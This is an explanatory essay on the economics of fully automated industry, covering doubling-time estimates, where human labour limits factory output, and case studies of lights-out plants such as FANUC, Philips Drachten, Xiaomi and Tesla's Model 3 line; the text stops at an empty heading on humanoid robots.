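# Human bottlenecks in industry and the growth of fully automated factories

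## What fully automated industry means and how its growth is measured

Fully automated industry is production in which machines do every task, including designing the product, putting up the building, running the production floor, repairing the equipment and deciding what to make next. No such industry exists. Researchers study it because it would remove a limit on industrial growth. Factories today can make more machines but not more workers, and a machine with nobody to run it adds little. If machines did all the work, factories could build more factories and the robots to staff them, and the time this takes would set the pace of growth. Several recent estimates put the doubling time at roughly a year, compared with more than two decades for world output now. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, named this process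 the "industrial explosion".

All of these estimates assume full automation and calculate how fast industry would then grow. They don't address whether or when full automation will happen. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Damon Binder, whose calculation is the most detailed so far, argues in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) that such forecasts amount to a prediction that full automation won't happen. This slightly oversimplifies the economists' position, because they can expect a great deal of automation and still think that the few remaining human tasks will hold output back. That objection doesn't apply once full automation is assumed, since no human tasks remain.

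### From one robot to a network of factories

People use "automated" to describe anything from a single welding arm to a whole economy, but a doubling time is meaningful mainly for systems close to a whole economy.

A robot is a machine that moves and handles things under the control of a program. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that industrial arms have exceeded human arms in precision and force for over half a century. But they could neither see nor think, so somebody had to program every motion in advance. An automated line connects a series of machines with conveyors so that nobody has to carry parts between them, but people still load material, clear jams and change tools.

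A lights-out factory, or dark factory, is a factory or part of one that runs for a stated time with nobody on the production floor. The stated time matters because the definition covers a workshop that cuts metal all night from stock the day shift loaded, and would also cover a plant that ran untouched for a month. In both cases people still do the design, purchasing and major repairs, and people at other firms make the machines.

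An automated factory network consists of mines, power plants, factories and transport that together produce more of themselves without human labour. A network's closure is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make, which is separate from how much labour it uses. A lights-out plant that makes ball bearings may use hardly any labour, but its closure is close to zero because its steel, grinding machines and electricity all come from elsewhere. Today's world economy has full closure, since it makes everything it consists of, including chip plants and mines, but it relies on the labour of billions of people.

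The network of machines reproduces itself as a whole, so no single machine has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes machines spread across a set of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Humanoid robots might do much of the early work, since most equipment is built for human hands, but the idea doesn't depend on them.

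### Growth rates and doubling times

If a quantity grows at a continuous yearly rate g, its size after t years is its starting size multiplied by e to the power gt. It has doubled when gt equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the doubling time in years is about 0.69 divided by g.

| Growth rate g, per year | Increase over one year | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
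| 0.03 | 3% | 23 years | 1.35 times |
| 0.35 | 42% | 2 years | about 33 times |
| 0.69 | about 100% | 1 year | about 1,000 times |
| 1.4 | about 300% | 6 months | about 1 million times |

The top row shows the current growth rate of world output, around 3% a year. The final column is arithmetic that nobody offers as a forecast, but it shows why a disagreement between "one year" and "two years" is large.

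A continuous growth rate of 0.69 a year means doubling in a year, because the growth compounds within the year. Reading it as 69% a year gives a doubling time of 16 months instead of 12. The growth of one product is also not evidence of how fast a network can grow. Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years while demand was high, whereas the number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently. Makers of solar panels could buy glass, aluminium, power and labour from an economy far larger than their own industry, and that economy hardly had to grow to supply them. A network that reproduces itself has no such outside supplier, so everything in it has to double.

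Growth at a constant rate is exponential, so each doubling adds more than the one before. Growth accelerates, as the term is used here, only when the growth rate g itself rises. Suppose a network starts with a doubling time of one year. At a constant rate, it doubles six times in six years and reaches 64 times its original size. If its growth rate instead doubles after every third doubling, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. The total time approaches six years as the doublings continue, so the formula makes the network infinitely large by then. That is impossible for a real network, so some limit missing from the formula must take effect earlier, and a forecaster who assumes acceleration has to identify that limit.

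Growth could also jump once to a faster steady rate. Trammell and Korinek's survey of the economics literature, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, lists a permanent increase in the growth rate as one possible effect of AI and gives the Industrial Revolution as the precedent. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson describes most of human history as three long periods of steady growth with quick transitions between them: foragers doubled their numbers and output every quarter of a million years, farmers about every thousand years, and industrial society every fifteen. Full automation with no further invention would produce another jump of this kind. Growth would keep accelerating afterwards only if machines also kept getting easier to make.

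### Why physical output and not GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces. To compare output in two years, statisticians hold prices fixed. Their choice of which year's prices to use usually has little effect on measured growth, but it has an enormous effect when some prices collapse.

Measured growth depends on which prices are used to value output. A hypothetical economy produces 50 machines and 50 haircuts a year, at a dollar each. Automation then raises the output of machines to 5,000 and cuts their price to one cent, while the number and price of haircuts stay the same. The economy has grown about fifty-fold at the old prices, roughly twofold at the new prices, and tenfold by the averaging formula behind the official US figures, applied in a single step.

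Binder does not convert his results into GDP because an industrial explosion would disrupt the prices that the conversion relies on. He adds that military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever its price. Avoiding GDP also keeps some arguments for slow growth out of the calculation. For example, childcare may remain human work and become very expensive relative to manufactured goods, which would slow GDP growth, but steel mills without employees don't use childcare as an input.

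Financial returns are similarly misleading. A robot that replaces a well-paid worker might earn back its price within months, but that figure depends on today's wages, which would not last if robots became abundant. Physical growth is better measured by how long a set of machines takes to make another set like it.

Tonnes of steel can't be added to kilowatt-hours, so Binder measures physical output in dollars at 2017 prices. The choice of unit hardly matters on the fastest steady growth path, where every industry grows at the same rate. It does matter before the economy reaches that path. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder finds that machinery and metals could double within months while electricity takes years. There is therefore no single date when "the economy" has doubled, and a claim that output will double by some date is hard to judge without knowing which output is meant.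 Binder chooses energy production as the best single proxy because every other industry uses energy.

### How the idea developed

The mathematician John von Neumann worked separately on both parts of the idea, economic growth and self-reproducing machines. His growth model, which he published in German in 1937 and in English in 1945, shows how to find the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow when it reinvests everything it makes. In the late 1940s he studied machines that could build copies of themselves from a supply of parts. NASA considered such machines at a 1980 summer study, whose proceedings are Freitas and Gilbreath's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). One chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), proposes a factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself, each able to do the same.

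Hanson brought the question into growth economics. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), he compared a world economy that grows at 4.3% a year, and so doubles every 16 years, with the same economy once machines can substitute for human labour, which doubles every 18 months. Later writers cite the 18-month figure as agreeing with theirs, but his mechanism differs from theirs because the whole speed-up comes from falling computer prices. With the values he chose, the growth rate under machine intelligence is (a + 0.27p) / 0.23, where a is general technical progress, at 0.01 a year, and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. He assumes their price halves every two years, which makes p about 0.35 and the growth rate 0.45. If p is zero, the formula gives 4.3%, the same rate as in the economy without machine intelligence.

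The reason is that Hanson conservatively assumed that doubling every input in his model raises output only about 1.7 times, so copying factories and machine workers can't sustain fast growth by itself. In a later blog post, he drops this assumption and writes that the economy could plausibly double every month or so if factories can make substitutes for nearly all workers. That is far faster than any rate Binder would get from industrial statistics.

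Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, put the question in its current form in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, when he asked how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce another equivalent set. He estimated less than a year at first and then a matter of months, assuming better designs and large savings from scale as well as no wages. In May 2025, Davidson and Hadshar published two short calculations that assume no improvement in physical technology. Both gave around a year, although at one point in the appendix they write "a few years".

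Binder replaced such rough ratios with an input–output table, which records what each industry buys from every other industry to make its output. In 2026 he used a US government table covering about 400 industries to calculate that an economy using present American methods, but with robots and computers in place of workers, could double about once a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling if producers can switch to other known methods that suit cheap labour.

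The people behind these sources have helped with one another's work, so the sources don't independently confirm one another. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting one of their two methods. Binder thanks Davidson for comments, and Shulman advised Davidson on an earlier report about the speed of AI progress.

Most of the recent work has not been peer reviewed either. Binder, who has a doctorate in physics from Princeton, works on the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. He posted his series on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where the closest thing to peer review is readers' comments. One reader argued that advanced computer chips could be the real bottleneck; Binder replied that he was sceptical but had not looked into it in detail. He also discloses that he wrote the appendices with heavy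 help from an AI system and that they are less polished than the main text. This matters because the appendices contain the equations and the treatment of the data. Davidson and Hadshar call their own piece a rough research note. However, Binder's main inputs are public statistics, so a sceptical economist could redo the central calculation.

### The order of the steps

An estimate of how fast fully automated industry could grow has to start with where labour limits output today, since automation can only speed up growth where a shortage of workers holds it back. Factories that already run without people then give some idea of how far industry is from full automation. The next step is to list what a self-sufficient network must contain and to price the robots and computers that would replace its workers. The maximum growth rate can then be calculated from an input–output table. That rate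 is too high because it leaves out construction time, the cost of changing energy sources, poorer ores and what people consume. The corrected rate describes a network that already exists, so the build-up from today's economy needs a separate model that allows for tasks that still need people, weak demand and legal limits. The final step, which depends on all the others, is to ask whether growth would accelerate and what would eventually stop it.

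## Finding where human labour limits industrial output

Industry can expand its supply of nearly everything it uses. When steel runs short, firms build another mill, and when lathes run short, existing lathes can cut the parts for new ones. But workers take about twenty years to raise and train, families rather than firms decide how many there will be, and a higher wage in one industry mostly draws people away from another. Binder regards this as the limit that has always held back physical production.

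On Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that factories can double physical capital within weeks or months, while the number of workers grows far more slowly. Since capital is of little use without workers, he argues, economies today have to grow mainly through innovation. His scenario of monthly doubling with machine workers uses an AK model, in which output equals a constant A times the capital stock K, so doubling capital always doubles output.

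Hanson's speeds look too high. He gives no source for them, and Forethought cites official figures in which US manufacturing added value in 2022 equal to about half of its physical capital, which suggests that capital would take two years to double, rather than weeks. But his argument only requires that machines multiply faster than people, which they clearly can. He counts only about five jumps to a faster growth rate since life began, so almost none of the thousands of feedback loops people could imagine produce one. He singles out this loop because standard growth theory already predicts a jump once factories can make labour.

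### Why more machines alone stop paying

A standard formula for output is Y = A × K^0.35 × L^0.65, where K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent 0.35 is the share of all income that goes to the owners of capital. Doubling the machines and buildings with the same number of workers multiplies output by 2^0.35, or about 1.27, while doubling both capital and workers doubles output.

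| Machines | Workers | Output | Output per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.62 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Adding machines without adding workers therefore still raises output, but by less each time. Suppose the capital stock is worth three years of output and 5% of it wears out each year. Capital's 35% share of income is then a return of 11.7% a year, or 6.7% after wear. If the machines double and the workforce doesn't, the return after wear falls to 2.4%. After another doubling it is slightly below zero, so the income from the machines no longer covers the cost of replacing them. If the workforce had also doubled each time, the return would still be 6.7%.

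The same numbers show why rich economies consume most of what they make. To grow by 3% a year and replace the 5% of its capital that wears out, this economy has to invest 8% of its capital stock each year. That stock is worth three years of output, so the investment takes 24% of output, and well over half of it replaces worn-out equipment. People consume the other 76% of output, close to Binder's figure of about four-fifths for the US economy.

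Investing more would raise growth only temporarily. If the economy permanently raised investment from 24% to 48% of output, output would eventually settle about 45% above its old path. It would then grow at 3% a year as before, because long-run growth comes from a growing workforce and better technology. Consumption would end up slightly lower, at about 75.5% of the old path's output instead of 76%. With machine workers, extra investment would raise the growth rate permanently.

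The formula is crude. Binder objects that models of this kind count barristers and bricklayers together as labour, and bulldozers and bridges together as capital. In a workshop that needs one operator per lathe, a second lathe adds nothing without a second operator, whereas a warehouse whose staff queue for forklifts might gain the full benefit of another forklift. The 27% is an average for a whole economy that has had time to adapt, so finding where labour limits output requires looking at particular plants.

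### A test for one plant or industry

A practical way to find what limits a plant's output is to check whether it could produce more with more machines, more staffed hours on its existing machines, or more orders, power or permits. Labour is the direct limit only if the plant needs more staffed hours. If it needs more machines, a shortage of workers to run them could still limit output.

The US Census Bureau asks managers of factories running below capacity almost this question. *Looking for Shortages of Skilled Labor in the Manufacturing Sector* (Stahl and Morin, 2013) lists the answers on the form, and managers can tick all that apply. The table shows the most relevant answers and what automation could do about each.

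| Manager's answer | What would raise output now | What cheap robots would change |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient local labour or skills | More staffed hours | They could fill the hours |
| Insufficient orders | More buyers | Little, unless lower costs lead to lower prices |
| Equipment limitations | More or better machines | Nothing at once, though they could help to make the machines |
| Insufficient materials | More output from suppliers | It depends on whether the suppliers lack workers |
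| Lack of fuel or electricity | More power | They could help to build power plants, which takes years |
| Environmental restrictions | A new permit or a cleaner process | Little |
| Not most profitable to run at capacity | A higher price or a lower cost | They could remove the extra pay for night shifts |

A shortage of materials at one firm may be caused by a shortage of labour at its supplier. If a car plant is waiting for castings from a foundry that can't find enough moulders, labour limits the output of cars, even though the plant's managers would report a shortage of materials.

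### What the plant capacity survey measures

The question about reasons is part of a larger survey, described in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)*. The Federal Reserve and the Defense Logistics Agency sponsor the survey, which helps the agency judge how well industry could supply the country in an emergency. The Bureau samples about 7,500 manufacturing and publishing plants. Managers report how many hours a week their plant runs and the value of what it makes, and estimate what it could make at full capacity and under emergency conditions. Dividing actual production by each estimate gives a full utilisation rate and an emergency utilisation rate.

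*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* treats full production as what a plant could make within its existing shifts, and emergency production as what it could make with staff around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation. A hypothetical plant runs one 40-hour shift a week and makes $8 million of goods a quarter. It could make $10 million in the same hours and $25 million with staff day and night, so its full utilisation rate is 80% and its emergency rate is 32%. The full rate excludes the 128 of 168 hours each week when the machines are idle.

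Even emergency production leaves time for maintenance, tool changes and cooling, so Binder adds a theoretical maximum at which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. He expects an automated economy to fall between emergency levels and this maximum, since robots could change tools faster than people but hot equipment would still have to cool. With free labour, his doubling time falls from 1.1 years at current utilisation to 0.82 at emergency levels and 0.5 at the maximum.

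The Federal Reserve uses the Census survey to benchmark its own, more current monthly index. US manufacturers ran at 76% of capacity in August 2026, and makers of electrical equipment at 86.6%, according to Trading Economics' *US Capacity Utilization Edges Up* (2026). The average for manufacturing since 1972 is 78.2%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2018) defines capacity as the most a plant could sustain on a realistic work schedule with normal downtime. These percentages therefore don't measure the share of the week in which machines run, and a factory that closes every night can still score close to 100%.

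Machines that sit idle for part of the day could make more than they do, but a lack of workers isn't necessarily the reason. Many plants close at night because the day shift can meet every order. A shortage of workers also lowers the measured utilisation rate, because the Federal Reserve's definition of capacity assumes that plants can get all the labour they need, so a low rate doesn't prove that workers are plentiful.

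Adding up the idle hours of every plant would also overstate what a country could produce with its present workforce. One plant can staff a night shift by hiring workers from nearby plants, but they can't all do this at once. Some industries, such as oil refining and chipmaking, have few idle hours to fill because their plants already run day and night.

### The case that orders run out before workers

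Most evidence from individual plants suggests that something other than labour limits their output today. The Federal Reserve's *Help Wanted* (2018), which uses the Census survey, found that only 12% of respondents at the end of 2016 gave insufficient labour or skills as a reason for producing below capacity. An older survey from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, found that nearly 65% of manufacturing plants had no vacancies and that 16.1% reported a problem with access to skilled workers. Neither survey describes the labour market of 2026, but neither suggests that a lack of staff was idling many factories.

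The business cycle gives stronger evidence that orders drive output from year to year. US manufacturing ran at 84.6% of capacity at its 1994–95 high and 63.4% at its 2009 low. Firms had lost customers in 2009 and were laying people off, so a shortage of workers didn't cause the drop. Reports of labour shortages also fall in recessions and rise again in expansions.

China has idle capacity too. Its industrial utilisation rate fell to 73.6% in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest in two years (Ferrer, 2026, *China Industrial Capacity Utilization Hits 2-Year Low*). The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the First Quarter of 2026* defines capacity as what plants could produce with the labour, materials, fuel and transport they need. A shortage of workers could therefore explain some of the gap between output and capacity, but a shortage of buyers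 seems the more natural explanation for much of it.

So robots would do little for many plants this year, but labour could still limit growth over a decade. If US manufacturers went from 76% of capacity to 100%, they would get a one-time rise in output of about 32%. Any growth after that would require new plants, which currently need people.

A survey of existing plants can't detect where labour limits industrial output. A manager who has filled every post will report no shortage, but this means only that the plant has enough people for its present size at present wages. The same manager might answer very differently if asked to double output in five years while every other manufacturer tried to do the same. The survey also misses factories that were never built because their owners expected to find no staff.

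The survey also misses permit refusals that prevent new plants from being built, because "environmental restrictions" on the form applies to a plant that is already running. The survey probably understates both labour and permits as limits on expansion, and automation would remove only the labour limit.

### Human work away from the production line

Much of the labour that limits expansion is work other than running production machines, such as maintenance and construction. Maintenance workers find out why a pump has failed and replace it, often in cramped spaces and with parts that need adapting. Construction crews prepare the ground, put up the building and connect the power. Construction matters more the faster an economy grows, and in Binder's calculation it rises from under 5% of output now to almost a fifth on the fastest growth path.

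Engineers design the product and the process, then adjust both when the first batches come out wrong. Managers choose suppliers, schedule the work and decide whether to build another plant. A factory with no workers on the production floor may still need all of these people, and doubling the number of such factories would take roughly twice as many engineers and managers.

This helps to explain why machines have taken over most of the old factory jobs without making economies grow faster. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of human work, 80 on the production line and 20 in design, building, repair and transport, and machines take over the 80. If the displaced workers move to the remaining jobs, and if demand and the supply of machines keep pace, the same workforce can make five times as much. After that, output again depends on the number of people available for the remaining 20 hours, so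 the economy is much richer but grows at its earlier rate.

In practice such gains arrive over decades, and many of the people machines replaced went to work in shops, hospitals and offices rather than building more factories. Steady automation can even produce ordinary growth. If it halves the human hours in an average product every 35 years, output per worker doubles over the same period, which is growth of 2% a year. An economy could automate at this pace for two centuries without its growth speeding up.

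The growth rate would change if production no longer needed human labour at any stage, including building the next factory. If a few tasks, or weak links, still need people, output may reach a higher level, but human labour can still limit its growth.

### When land was the limit

Land once limited growth in a similar way. Before steam power, most energy came from land, as fodder for horses and wood for fires, and England's supply of land was fixed. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses records of wages and population to estimate how much this limit mattered between 1250 and 1870.

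The method relies on the fact that wages fall when more people work the same land. Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved England's population, and real wages rose substantially. By 1630, population and wages were both back almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which implies that productivity had hardly changed. After that, wages and population began to rise together, which requires an economy that can produce more from the same land.

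They also estimated the elasticity of output with respect to land, which is the exponent on land in a formula like the one above. It was 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution and fell to 0.29 by 1860. Doubling people and capital on the same land would raise output by only 38% at the earlier value, compared with 64% at the later one. A version of the model that allows for changes in the number of days people worked gives a similar fall, from 0.49 to 0.22.

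Rents provide evidence that land became less important to England's economy. The population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and the capital stock also grew fast. If land had remained as important as before, it should have become very expensive. Rents rose only modestly, because coal had replaced much of what land used to supply.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity grew by 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by about 5% a decade afterwards. If they hold the role of land constant, they need 16% a decade to fit the same data. Much of what looks like faster invention was therefore land becoming less of a limit on output, although they acknowledge that one could count this as productivity growth in a less detailed model.

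*Explosive growth from substitution* applies this history to AI, with labour in the place of land. It compares the information economy of 1970 to 2022 with England's cities and early industries before 1800, which were inventive and growing but still limited by land. According to the essay, the move away from land would have been enough by itself to produce the takeoff in growth. This is a stronger claim than that of its source, Bouscasse and colleagues, who attribute a substantial portion of growth to the move but still find that productivity growth sped up.

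The parallel between steam replacing land and automation replacing labour is better evidence for the mechanism than for how quickly automation would happen. Steam took a century to halve land's importance, whereas full automation would reduce labour's to zero. Steam also replaced land mainly as a source of energy, while people do thousands of different jobs. The essay concedes that labour's uses are far more diverse than farmland's, and that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s.

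It proposes adding up the human labour in the whole supply chain behind AI services, from chip design to power generation, to see whether labour's share is falling. According to the paper, there is no known serious attempt to do this. Rapid growth in AI sales would mean much less for industrial growth if each new data centre still needed as many electricians as the last.

### Getting more from the existing workforce

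Industry could also ease the labour limit before robots are good enough to replace people. Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar call this stage "AI-directed human labour". Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and an AI system would watch the job, give advice in real time and coordinate many people on one project. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to come before fully automated factories because it needs better AI but not better robots. They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold.

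The estimate multiplies three factors:

- **More productive workers, about 2 times.** US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies within firms put the best workers at 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- **Better-run organisations, about 3 times.** The top firms are around three times as productive as the average firm.
- **More manual workers, about 2 times.** People whose office work AI has taken over would move into physical jobs.

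The product is 12, which they round to 10. They say they are uncertain about the size of these gains, and the figures come from differences among existing workers and firms rather than from any trial of AI direction.

Several of the inputs look too high. The wage range compares the lowest-paid workers with the best-paid, who earn only a third more than a worker at the midpoint of $19.50. Wages also differ for reasons other than skill, such as location and danger. The factors for workers and firms probably overlap, because top firms produce more partly because they employ better people. Top firms may also have newer machines, which their competitors cannot get through advice.

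The larger problem is that the estimate increases labour but leaves out the machines, the reverse of the problem at the start of this section. With the exponents used earlier, doubling both the number of workers and what each can do raises output about 2.5 times, rather than fourfold, if the capital stock stays fixed. Multiplying by three for better organisation gives a total increase of 7.4 times. If better workers already account for part of the top firms' lead, the total increase could be nearer five times.

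The estimate could also be too low, for two reasons. The formula doesn't allow for extra workers running machines that now stand idle at night, and AI direction might surpass the best human managers instead of just matching them. Davidson and Hadshar mention the possibility of exceeding the best workers as a reason to round up.

Even so, producing ten times the goods would require roughly ten times the steel and electricity. US utilities ran at about 74% of capacity in 2026, so existing plants could produce roughly a third more. Well-directed crews could build new power stations and mills faster than they do now, but physical output could not rise tenfold until those were finished. A few-fold increase over several years seems easier to defend than a quick tenfold one.

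Forethought treats this as a one-time gain, because people can only work so efficiently. A full tenfold rise would equal a little over three doublings, which a network that doubles every year would achieve in about three years and four months. The workforce would be no larger afterwards, and further growth would again depend on machines that can replace workers.

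## Checking how far factories run without people today

In lights-out factories, people have usually moved to the day shift, the maintenance team or a control room, although news reports often describe these factories as having no workers. They are good evidence of what machines can do unattended, once the reader has worked out which jobs people still do.

Definitions of "lights-out" also differ. *Lights-out factory*, a page from Siemens, a German company that sells factory software, describes a plant that needs no people on site, though they can watch from elsewhere and step in when an alert arrives. Assembly Magazine's *Lights-out automation* defines it as production in which human hands never touch the product. A plant with a dozen mechanics on every shift could meet the magazine's definition if they touched only the machines.

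### Questions to ask about a dark factory

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Which steps run without people? | A plant may cut metal automatically and still assemble and pack by hand |
| For how long? | Running overnight takes a few racks of material, while running for a month takes an automated warehouse |
| Who loads material and takes away finished goods? | The day shift may fill the racks that the machines empty at night |
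| Who changes tools, clears jams and does repairs? | Companies may not count technicians as production workers |
| Who programs the machines and sets up new products? | An outside firm may do this, so its staff don't appear in the plant's headcount |
| How many hours of human work go into each unit, on and off the floor? | This figure shows how much labour the plant has saved |

The work of loading machines is easy to overlook. Robots at the US Postal Service move 300,000 trays of mail a day, according to *Shining a Light on the Lack of Fully Automated "Dark Factories"*, an article from the US construction and automation company Gray. People still drive the forklifts, move loaded pallets and swap full containers for empty ones to keep the sorting robots supplied.

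The last question matters most for growth, and companies seldom answer it. Suppose a plant makes 2,000 pumps a day with 100 people on the floor and 20 technicians, programmers and planners, all working eight hours. Each pump takes 0.48 hours of labour. Automation then cuts the floor staff to 10 but raises the number of other workers to 40, counting contractors, while output stays the same. The owner can truthfully announce 90% fewer production workers, but labour per pump has fallen by only 58%, to 0.2 hours.

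### FANUC's robot plants

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, runs the most famous dark factory, near Mount Fuji. *No lights, no workers* (Lam, 2025) traces the usual figures to CNN Money, which reported that in 2003 the plant built about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to a month. Machine Design's *Barely There* gives the same figures but attributes them to "one estimate".

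The claim that a factory can run for a month without people has some technical support. *Direct input and output system*, a paper that draws on an interview with the engineer Tetsuro Mori, describes a FANUC manufacturing system that ran unattended for 720 hours, or 30 days. According to the paper, Mori's automated material handling was as essential as the robots. A machine that finishes a part every 20 minutes needs 2,160 blanks in 720 hours, so somebody has to stock them in advance and another machine has to fetch them in the right order.

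A factory can still need people even if one of its systems can run unattended for a month. McKinsey consultant Tilley reports in *Automation, robotics, and the factory of the future* that four workers per shift supervise one FANUC plant where robots make robots. Both accounts could be true if the machining cells run unattended while a few people supervise the rest of the plant.

FANUC's current description of its factories is more modest than the popular claim that they run unattended for a month. In *Introduction of Factories*, the company says its machining factories can run unmanned "for long hours, including nights and weekends". A weekend from Friday evening to Monday morning is about 60 hours, a twelfth of a month. Servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive a robot's motors, are the only product for which FANUC claims to have automated every process, from fitting circuit boards to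 final testing. At the robot factory, it describes automatic transport and testing of assembled robots. Workers assemble the heavy parts of its moulding and wire-cutting machines together with collaborative robots, which are built to operate safely beside people.

Robots have helped to build robots for over two decades. At FANUC they machine, cast and paint parts, assemble electronics and load machine tools. But the claim that a factory reproduces itself for a month without people combines the longest reported time for unattended machining with the output of a whole plant that has staff.

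### The Philips shaver plant

Articles usually describe the Philips factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands, as having 128 robots and nine workers, but they differ on what the workers do. Tilley lists nine "production workers", while Machine Design's *Full Automation* (2023) lists nine quality assurance workers. Gray reports fewer than ten people on site for quality assurance.

In the New York Times report *Skilled Work, Without the Worker*, Markoff (2012) also counted 128 robot arms at Drachten but found several dozen workers per shift. The plant ran three shifts a day, so assembly probably employed a hundred people or more. That was still about a tenth of the staff at a sister plant in China that assembled shavers by hand. Markoff reported from the factory and interviewed the engineer in charge of the line, so his count deserves more weight than the figure of nine. The smaller number might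 cover one job category or a later year.

The count also depends on how much of the site is treated as part of the factory. Evertiq's older report, *Philips shed 100 workers in Holland*, gives 1,500 employees for the whole Drachten site. Many of them presumably did work that the assembly line needed, such as engineering and making parts, although the report may predate some or all of the robots.

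Drachten also shows that making automation reliable can make it less flexible. According to Assembly Magazine, Philips wanted equipment that could still make shavers economically in ten years, without knowing what those shavers would look like. The builders used nine lines of five to eight self-contained cells. Yet *Handling capabilities as enabler of mass customization in the consumer goods sector*, a project summary from the European manufacturing research association EFFRA, describes lines that each make only one to three very similar variants. The order of the steps can't change and the parts can differ only slightly, because the measures that keep the process stable also make it rigid.

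### Xiaomi's phone factory

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, opened a phone factory in 2024 with 11 production lines and the capacity to make 10 million phones a year. Running nonstop at full capacity, each line would finish a phone about every 35 seconds. Lam writes that the factory runs around the clock "without any human presence", but he quotes Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, as saying only that machines do all of the "key processes". The quote doesn't cover who loads components, repairs equipment or does other work that Xiaomi doesn't consider key.

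Many accounts confuse this plant with Xiaomi's car factory in Beijing, which is nearly nine times as large. More than 700 robots there help complete a car every 76 seconds. Lam describes few workers in sight, rather than none. Xiaomi has also spent 2026 testing humanoid robots on car production jobs, which would make little sense if machines already did everything.

### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla's failure with the Model 3 is more informative than most success stories because the company publicly explained what went wrong. Its factory in Fremont, California, was already ambitious in 2012, when Markoff described robots there that could each weld, rivet, bond and install a component. For the Model 3, which went into production in July 2017, Elon Musk wanted a factory so automated that Tesla staff called it the "alien dreadnought".

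Tesla planned to make 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017. It made 260 in the whole third quarter and 2,425 in the fourth. The first serious delay was in Nevada, where an automated line packed battery cells into modules. Tesla told shareholders that outside suppliers had built parts of the first two of the line's four zones, and that it had to take over and redesign those two zones.

Tesla also had trouble automating final assembly in Fremont. It had installed a network of conveyors to carry parts to the line, but Musk told CBS in April 2018 that the company had removed it because it was crazily complex and didn't work. Musk told investors that May that another robot, which had to pick up fibreglass mats and lay them on top of the battery pack, couldn't grip the fluffy material reliably. Engineers then tested cars with and without the mats, found no difference in noise, and removed both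 the mats and the robot.

On 13 April 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake", that it was his mistake, and that "humans are underrated". Tesla replaced some automated steps with manual or partly manual ones, a change it called temporary. It also built another assembly line in a large tent beside the factory. In the last week of June 2018 it made just over 5,000 Model 3s, six months late.

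Robots kept welding the car bodies throughout. Automation failed at moving and fitting parts, partly because Tesla introduced so many new machines at once. The episode also predates the AI models that now control some robots, so it is weak evidence about what robots could do in 2026. Engineers can sometimes remove a task that is hard for machines instead of automating it, as with the mats.

### Why the last tasks are hard

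A robot can describe where a rigid part is with three numbers for position and three for orientation, but a cable or a piece of cloth can take countless shapes and changes shape when the robot touches it. People plug in a cable mostly by feel. To do the same, a robot has to find the loose end, grip it without bending the connector, turn it to match the socket, push hard enough to close the latch without breaking it, and check that the latch has closed. An error at any step makes the next one harder.

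At a solar-panel factory that Markoff visited, the tasks left to people fit this description. Robots strung the cells together and sealed them under glass, while workers trimmed excess material, threaded wires and drove a few screws.

Parts also arrive at slightly different angles, with oil on them, or under changing light. Factories usually remove this variation with fixtures and feeders that present every part in the same way. This works well until the product changes, because the fixtures fit only the old one. Gray reports that IBM closed an automated keyboard plant because its robots couldn't handle variations in the product line.

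Only long production runs can absorb the cost of new fixtures and programs. If retooling a cell costs $300,000, it adds 30 cents to each of a million products but $30 to each of ten thousand. A person can often learn the new job in a morning. Vijay Narayan of the consultancy Cognizant thinks that a plant might gain a lot by automating somewhere between 75% and 98% of its work, but that people remain cheaper than robots for some of the remaining tasks (Bowman 2026, *Factories Minus People*).

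Recovering from faults is the most demanding requirement for running unattended. Suppose a line has 50 stations, each of which needs a person to fix a fault once every 24 hours on average. Somebody then has to step in about every half hour. For the line to have an even chance of running for a whole month without help, each station would have to average nearly six years between faults that need a person.

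Machining is easier to run unattended than assembly because the machines can work independently. If one of 50 lathes breaks a tool at midnight, the other 49 keep running until morning, whereas a stopped station on an assembly line soon stops everything behind it. This is probably much of the reason FANUC's machining is unmanned while its assembly is staffed. A robot that could notice a dropped screw, pick it up and try again would do more for unattended assembly than one that worked slightly faster.

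### Humanoid and general-purpose robots

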